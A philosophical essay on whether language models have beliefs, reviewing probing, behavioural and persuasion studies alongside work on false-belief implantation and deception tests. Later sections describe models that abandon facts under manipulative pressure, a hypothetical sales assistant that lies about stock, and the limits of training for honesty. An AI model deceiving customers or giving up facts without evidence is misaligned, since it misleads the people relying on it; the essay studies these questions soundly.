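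Schwitzgebel sees a similar problem in explaining actions. When Cynthia gets up for a drink, an industrial-strength representationalist must hold that some exact set of representations caused her to do so. Perhaps it included "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge door" but not "there's beer in the fridge". Schwitzgebel thinks it would be absurd to use a perfect brain scanner to find out which representations were involved, since both beliefs are good explanations of what she did.

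A Smallville agent's memory stream is a text file, so anyone can check which sentences it contains. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the agents satisfy Fodor's theory and that their language of thought is English. But if the file contains the sentence "The party starts at five", the agent could also tell a neighbour that the party starts before six, which isn't in the file. We would have no practical reason to credit the agent with only the first belief. So the distinction between stored and derived information can be real in a machine and still not match how we ascribe beliefs.

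These arguments are weaker against Moore and Botterill's version of representationalism, which allows beliefs to take the form of maps, images or remembered smells as well as sentences. A single map of the kitchen could replace many sentences about beer. Moore and Botterill would still have to say which of the map's many implications Cynthia believes.

### The wrong standard for other minds

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum base their theory of belief on human psychology. In their view, people acquire beliefs automatically, feel discomfort when they face evidence against them, and hold them more strongly over time if left alone. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, thinks language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

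Schwitzgebel thinks this is a reason not to apply such conditions outside our own species. He imagines an alien whose mind is built as differently from ours as possible, but who recoils in horror from an advertisement for plaid dungarees and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most people would say the alien finds the dungarees hideous. If we reserved "belief" for minds built like ours and invented another word for the alien's state, we would soon want a third word for what the two states have in common, and that third word would be the most useful.

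This fits badly with his concession in the blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* that he would abandon dispositionalism if researchers found a single inner structure shared by everyone who believes, for example, that their daughter is at school. If the alien can believe things too, a discovery about human brains shouldn't change his mind. The argument from the alien is the better one, but the alien feels horror, so the argument doesn't show whether robots without experiences can believe.

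Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge, reaches a similar conclusion while setting consciousness aside. He compares belief with vision. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different kinds of cell, which have opposite electrical responses to it. A biologist who studies vertebrate vision should include the vertebrate kind of cell in the definition of vision, but one who studies animal vision needs a more general definition. Similarly, human psychology may be the right guide to what belief is in humans, but not to what it is across intelligent systems as a whole.

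A very general definition of belief might also apply to chess computers, which we describe as wanting to win and believing that a move is good. Shevlin replies that a chess computer's "beliefs" are confined to the game, while those of language models cover almost every subject people write about and can combine to produce new ideas. He admits that a model loses much of what it learns in a conversation when the conversation ends, and that the model doesn't feel anguish at giving up a cherished belief. But human beliefs also vary in how long they last and how much we care about them. We quickly forget where we put our glasses and feel little about it, whereas religious convictions can last a lifetime.

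Shevlin therefore proposes that belief comes in degrees along several dimensions, so models can have some belief-like states without matching people. This is close to Schwitzgebel's idea of in-between belief, but Shevlin leaves open how much experience matters, while Schwitzgebel makes it a large part of the human pattern.

### Looking for beliefs inside models

Researchers can examine a language model's inner workings much more closely than a person's. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose doing so because, when they wrote, models did little except produce text, and nobody could test their beliefs by offering them bets for money. Models that carry out long tasks have since weakened this reason. Herrmann and Levinstein want to know whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses the mark in deciding what to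 write.

A probe is one tool for testing whether a language model treats a sentence as true. It is a small, separate program whose only input is some of the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the sentence.

Herrmann and Levinstein set four criteria, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. *Accuracy* means the probe's readings are mostly true on subjects the model should know about, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. *Coherence* means the readings are consistent. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" 0.1, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result. *Uniformity* means the same representation works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. *Use* means the representation guides what the model does.

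No single criterion is enough to identify belief. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were accurate on their own test sentences, none of which contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Coherence alone doesn't identify belief, because a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as one that tracked what the model takes to be true.

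Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria. They trained linear probes to find a single direction in the activations that separates true sentences from false ones. They probed the residual stream, which carries information from one layer of the model to the next, and individual attention heads, which move information between words. To test whether the model uses such a direction, they pushed the activations along it and observed what the model did.

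| Criterion | What Mendozza and Søgaard found |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models were strongly sensitive to whether sentences were true |
| Use | Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour |
| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Training probes on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects |

The results were particularly encouraging for individual attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical theories, including a minimal form of functionalism. The result for use matters most, because it shows that the models' behaviour depends on something related to what the probes detect. The result for uniformity is weaker evidence, since training a probe on many subjects favours a direction that works for all of them. The moderate result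 for coherence is a weakness by Schwitzgebel's standards too, since belief* requires consistency.

Probes read the activations that a model produces when it is given a sentence, and the model might work out only then that, for example, 112 is not divisible by 3. A probe may therefore detect something closer to what Schwitzgebel calls judgment than to a lasting belief.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), see good evidence that language models have internal representations, but consider it an open question whether they have stable dispositions to act. If they are right, models may come closer to meeting a representationalist's standard for belief than a dispositionalist's.

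But researchers still have to decide what the representations represent. Friedman and Duede want them to rely on behaviour for this, and the probes that failed on negated sentences show why. Those probes had found a real difference in the activations, which seemed to track truth until researchers tried other sentences. The test of whether a model uses a representation is also partly behavioural, since researchers change an activation and see what the model does. If the model then treats false sentences as true across many subjects and wordings, they have some reason to call what they changed a representation of truth. If its answers only become more hesitant, they may have found something closer to confidence.

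## Experiments on how models behave

To believe* something, a model has to answer questions about it consistently, use it when it is relevant to something else, and keep doing both unless new evidence turns up. Neither of the two most informative studies of whether models do this was designed to test Schwitzgebel's account, and each bears on only some of his conditions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder examined whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its decisions. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) asked whether models hold any facts so firmly that they keep them even after losing an argument.

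Consistency is the easiest condition to test, because researchers can repeat a question. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes such a test, using questions for which neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models that researchers had trained further on a narrow task often took incompatible positions on subjects such as AI safety. So narrow training can bring back a problem like the one GPT-4 had with manganese.

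### One number behind sixteen answers

A model could give the same answer every time and still not use that answer when making decisions. Smolin and Wilder therefore asked nine models for decisions as well as opinions. They used 500 cases from each of three domains, and each case had one unknown with two possible values. In the medical cases, the unknown was whether a patient with a given profile had chronic kidney disease. In the cases from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, it was whether a particular player was one. The social science cases described experiments, and the model had to predict whether one condition would produce a higher average result than another.

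The language model answered 16 questions about each case, each from a fresh prompt. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder used the answers to one kind of question to predict the answers to the other, in cases they had not used to fit their statistical model. The statistical model first used the known answers to estimate *z*, a single number between 0 and 1 that stands for the language model's degree of belief, and then predicted the other answers only from *z*.

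Suppose a model puts the chance that a patient has kidney disease at 30 per cent, and its other two reports agree. We might then estimate *z* at 0.3, which is odds of 3 to 7. (The real procedure works with a spread of plausible values.) We want to predict whether the model will accept a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. This bet breaks even at a probability of 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. If the model applies that threshold, the formula amounts to:

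odds of accepting = (odds of *z* ÷ odds of the threshold)ᵝ

The power β measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief. Here, 3/7 divided by 1/4 is about 1.7. If β is 1, the odds of accepting are 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63 per cent. If β is 10, the odds are about 219 to 1, so the model will almost certainly accept. The table gives predictions for this imaginary patient at the four bet sizes in the study.

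| Points won if the patient has the disease | Break-even probability | Chance of accepting if β = 1 | Chance of accepting if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 46% | 18% |
| 4 | 20% | 63% | over 99% |
| 9 | 10% | 79% | over 99% |
| 19 | 5% | 89% | over 99% |

With β at 10, the model usually turns down the one bet that would lose points on average and takes the others. With β at 1, it still tends to make the better choice, but its degree of belief is much less useful for predicting what it will do. Stating the payoffs in the question also helps address Chisholm's objection that behaviour depends on desires as well as beliefs, because it tells the model what to aim for.

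The predictions were good for the most capable models. Smolin and Wilder measured concordance, which is how often the predictions put two differing answers in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5, and predictions for the strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. The predictions also accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in these models' answers (R²). Predictions for weaker models scored much lower because those models' decisions depended only loosely on *z*. For the best models, asking for a probability once gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of using all the other answers.

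Smolin and Wilder also presented equivalent choices as a bet, as a probability threshold, or in terms of the penalties for different mistakes. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same choice under another description. The strongest models showed little of this difference. A formula fitted to two of the descriptions in two of the domains could predict their choices under the third description in the third domain.

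The formula's simplicity matters because, as Wilder points out in a blog post, a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and we can make any behaviour look rational by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. The formula allows only one kind of link, in which an action becomes steadily more likely as *z* rises. When Smolin and Wilder tried a second hidden number or a more flexible curve, their predictions hardly improved.

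This is good evidence that strong models use their estimates when making decisions, as belief* requires, and that they do so consistently across different wordings. It is not evidence of stability, because Smolin and Wilder studied only single-shot problems with a yes-or-no unknown and put the patient's profile in every prompt. The model made much the same judgment each time it read the profile, but they did not try to persuade it to change that judgment.

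### Twenty turns of pressure

Sokol and colleagues tried to talk language models out of five well-established facts: the Earth is round, astronauts landed on the Moon, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. In each conversation they proposed the corresponding falsehood, which the model rejected, and then kept pressing the model for up to 20 turns. They raised philosophical doubts about whether a model can know anything, appealed to friendship and trust, used the model's own concessions against it, and criticised its way of arguing. They offered no evidence against the fact. They ran every conversation five times, with eight models available in October 2025 and then with eight successors in February 2026.

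A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment about the fact. Admitting some uncertainty while still affirming the fact didn't count, nor did discussing the falsehood as a hypothetical.

All eight October models gave way to appeals to friendship or partnership, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the February models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, identified these appeals as manipulative and rejected their premise. They kept to the fact even when the user threatened to end the conversation. But Sokol and colleagues eventually got all the February models to give way too, by questioning their ability to know anything and the way they argued.

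A model counted as giving way if it did so in any of the five runs, so the results show that a model can give way, but not how often. The main results don't distinguish a model that says the Earth is flat from one that declines to judge. Sokol and colleagues were also looking for something stronger than belief*. They define a core belief as one that a person will protect even when they can't answer a challenge to it, because so many other beliefs depend on it. Schwitzgebel asks only that the dispositions be fairly stable, and a model that kept to a fact in four conversations out of five might well meet that standard.

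Sokol and colleagues also did not run the same conversations with people. They predict that people would more often admit they had no answer and keep the belief anyway, which no model did at the point where it gave in. That seems likely to me, at least for arithmetic, but they haven't tested it.

The results still count against stability, because the models changed their answers without receiving any evidence against the facts. They kept their original answers while they had a rebuttal and abandoned them when they had none left. Newer models may keep their answers for longer, given how much changed between October and February.

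A model can answer separate questions about a fact coherently and still abandon the fact in a long conversation, because the two experiments test different dispositions. In a fresh conversation, the model responds only to the question. After 20 turns, it also responds to what it has already conceded, some of which it may have to contradict to keep affirming the fact. On Schwitzgebel's account, the model has a mixed profile, as Ellen does with her Spanish nouns, and we can describe when it affirms the fact and when it doesn't without deciding which response reveals its real belief.

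How mixed the profile is depends on what changes besides the model's agreement. If a model agrees that the Earth is flat but still plans a flight from Santiago to Sydney as if the Earth were round, it may only be humouring the user, and we could excuse what it said as we excused stingy Joe. GPT-4o went beyond agreeing and described a sun that circles above the flat Earth like a lamp, though Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that this could be pretence too. It would also help to know whether models return to the facts later in the conversation, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the conversations continued after a model gave way.

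### Stated beliefs and bets

Models can also depart from the pattern without any pressure, by saying one thing and doing another. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to forecast events from Metaculus, a forecasting site, then showed them the market's probabilities and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that thinks an event is 70 per cent likely should bet on it if the market's probability is 60 per cent. No model bet in line with its stated beliefs more than 79 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini bet against theirs more often than not.

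Seeing the market's probability might reasonably make a model less sure of its own, but moving from 70 per cent toward 60 would justify only a smaller bet, not a bet on the other side. The models weren't betting at random either. They mostly chose the same sides when Pal and colleagues changed the payoff rule, and most could bet correctly on a fair coin. Their dispositions to bet were fairly steady but didn't match what they said.

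Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers to other questions were wrong, to test whether they kept confident answers more often than doubtful ones. They scored this on a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means that the model always became more likely to keep an answer as its confidence rose. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. Gemini scored below zero on one set of questions, which means it tended to keep its less confident answers more often.

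These models are all older than the strongest ones in Smolin and Wilder's study, whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities much better. Khurram Yamin and colleagues test this fit differently in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). If a model puts a patient's risk of illness at 30 per cent, and its decision whether to screen helps predict illness beyond what the 30 per cent figure does, the model must have used something that its stated belief left out. Wilder, who also worked on this study, reports that strong models come close to passing this test.

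### Training models to believe falsehoods

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a model false beliefs and measured how deeply it held them. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if a falsehood were true. One falsehood was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They then gave the model tasks where the falsehood was relevant but not mentioned, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

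The model often used the falsehood in these tasks. It usually kept to the falsehood when Slocum and colleagues warned that its training had included something false, and through four turns of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. When the falsehood was only in the prompt, the model still used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) later combined the two methods by training a model on documents that matched facts in its prompt. This worked better than prompting alone, but the beliefs still didn't survive a long argument.

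Repeating a statement is therefore a poor guide to whether a model believes* it. The trained model came much closer to meeting Schwitzgebel's conditions, since it used the falsehood in other tasks and held on to it under pressure. But the method worked badly for falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge. Much like Ellen, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

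### When is a false answer a lie?

Suppose a model asserts P but acts as if P were false. On Schwitzgebel's account, whether it believes* P depends on its other dispositions and on whether anything explains the assertion. Imagine a sales assistant program that tells a customer a sofa is in stock while ordering more from the factory because the warehouse is empty. If it has been instructed to close every sale, and everything else it does fits an empty warehouse, it believes* that the sofa is out of stock and is deceiving the customer. Nothing comparable explains the conflicting answers of the model trained on false physics, so that model is in between believing* and not believing*, and it would be misleading to call either answer a lie.

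Tests for deception depend on this distinction, because deceiving someone means knowingly misleading them. Smolin and Wilder give the example of MASK, which tests whether models lie by comparing what they say with beliefs that researchers can elicit from them. If a model has no settled belief* on a subject, such a test may count an inconsistency as a lie. Strong models' stated probabilities predict their decisions very well, which is encouraging, but Smolin and Wilder did not give the models a reason to hide what they believed, as a deceptive model would have.

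Friedl and colleagues show why training can't simply remove the problem. They imagine a weather-reporting system whose developers see the same instrument readings as it does, but can't check whether the sun was shining. The system could learn to report its own best guess, or to give whatever answer the developers would judge correct. The two answers may match throughout training and differ later. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. A superficialist can accept this, because a system's dispositions include what it would do in situations that never came up in training.

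### Whose beliefs are they?

A sceptic could accept all these findings and still deny that the dispositions belong to any one subject. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, propose that we think of a chatbot as playing a role, even when it seems to deceive, much as an actor who plays Iago isn't lying to Othello. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan treats the underlying model as a simulator that produces many possible characters at once. On this view, a model that gives way about the shape of the Earth may have switched from playing a careful expert to playing a trusting friend, with neither character changing its beliefs.

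*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a guessing game in which a model has to secretly choose an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. If the model never writes its choice down, its answers so far may fit a teapot and a kettle equally well, and there may be no fact about which one it chose.

Others think the characters can have beliefs. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the character we talk to is real and has a mind, with beliefs and desires that continue through a conversation. It leaves open whether the character is conscious.

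The philosopher David Chalmers avoids part of this dispute by speaking of quasi-beliefs. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes it. Quasi-belief is close to belief*, which Chalmers (2025) describes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* as a way to sidestep questions about consciousness. Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that even ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user, and that we eventually need to know whether a model's beliefs are real. The ELIZA objection applies less to belief*, because a system must draw conclusions and use them to meet its conditions.

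Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that quasi-beliefs belong to a virtual entity tied to a particular conversation and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. He answers the objection that models are too unstable to have quasi-beliefs by arguing that a core of consistency is enough, even if a model has no quasi-beliefs about some subjects. This is a good answer to lapses about the periodic table, but it is less convincing for Sokol and colleagues' results, because we would expect the core to include arithmetic and the shape of the Earth, and the models gave way within a single conversation.

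On Chalmers's view, Smolin and Wilder's main result shows agreement among 16 short-lived entities rather than consistency in one, because their 16 questions came in separate prompts. To test how much this matters, they had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times and give several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict answers that followed another, but answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted each other better.

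So some of these dispositions belong to the model as a whole, and others develop within a conversation. We can apply Schwitzgebel's account to both kinds. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a model needs to know what it will say about a drug in any new conversation, while a doctor an hour into discussing a patient with it needs to know what it will say in that conversation.
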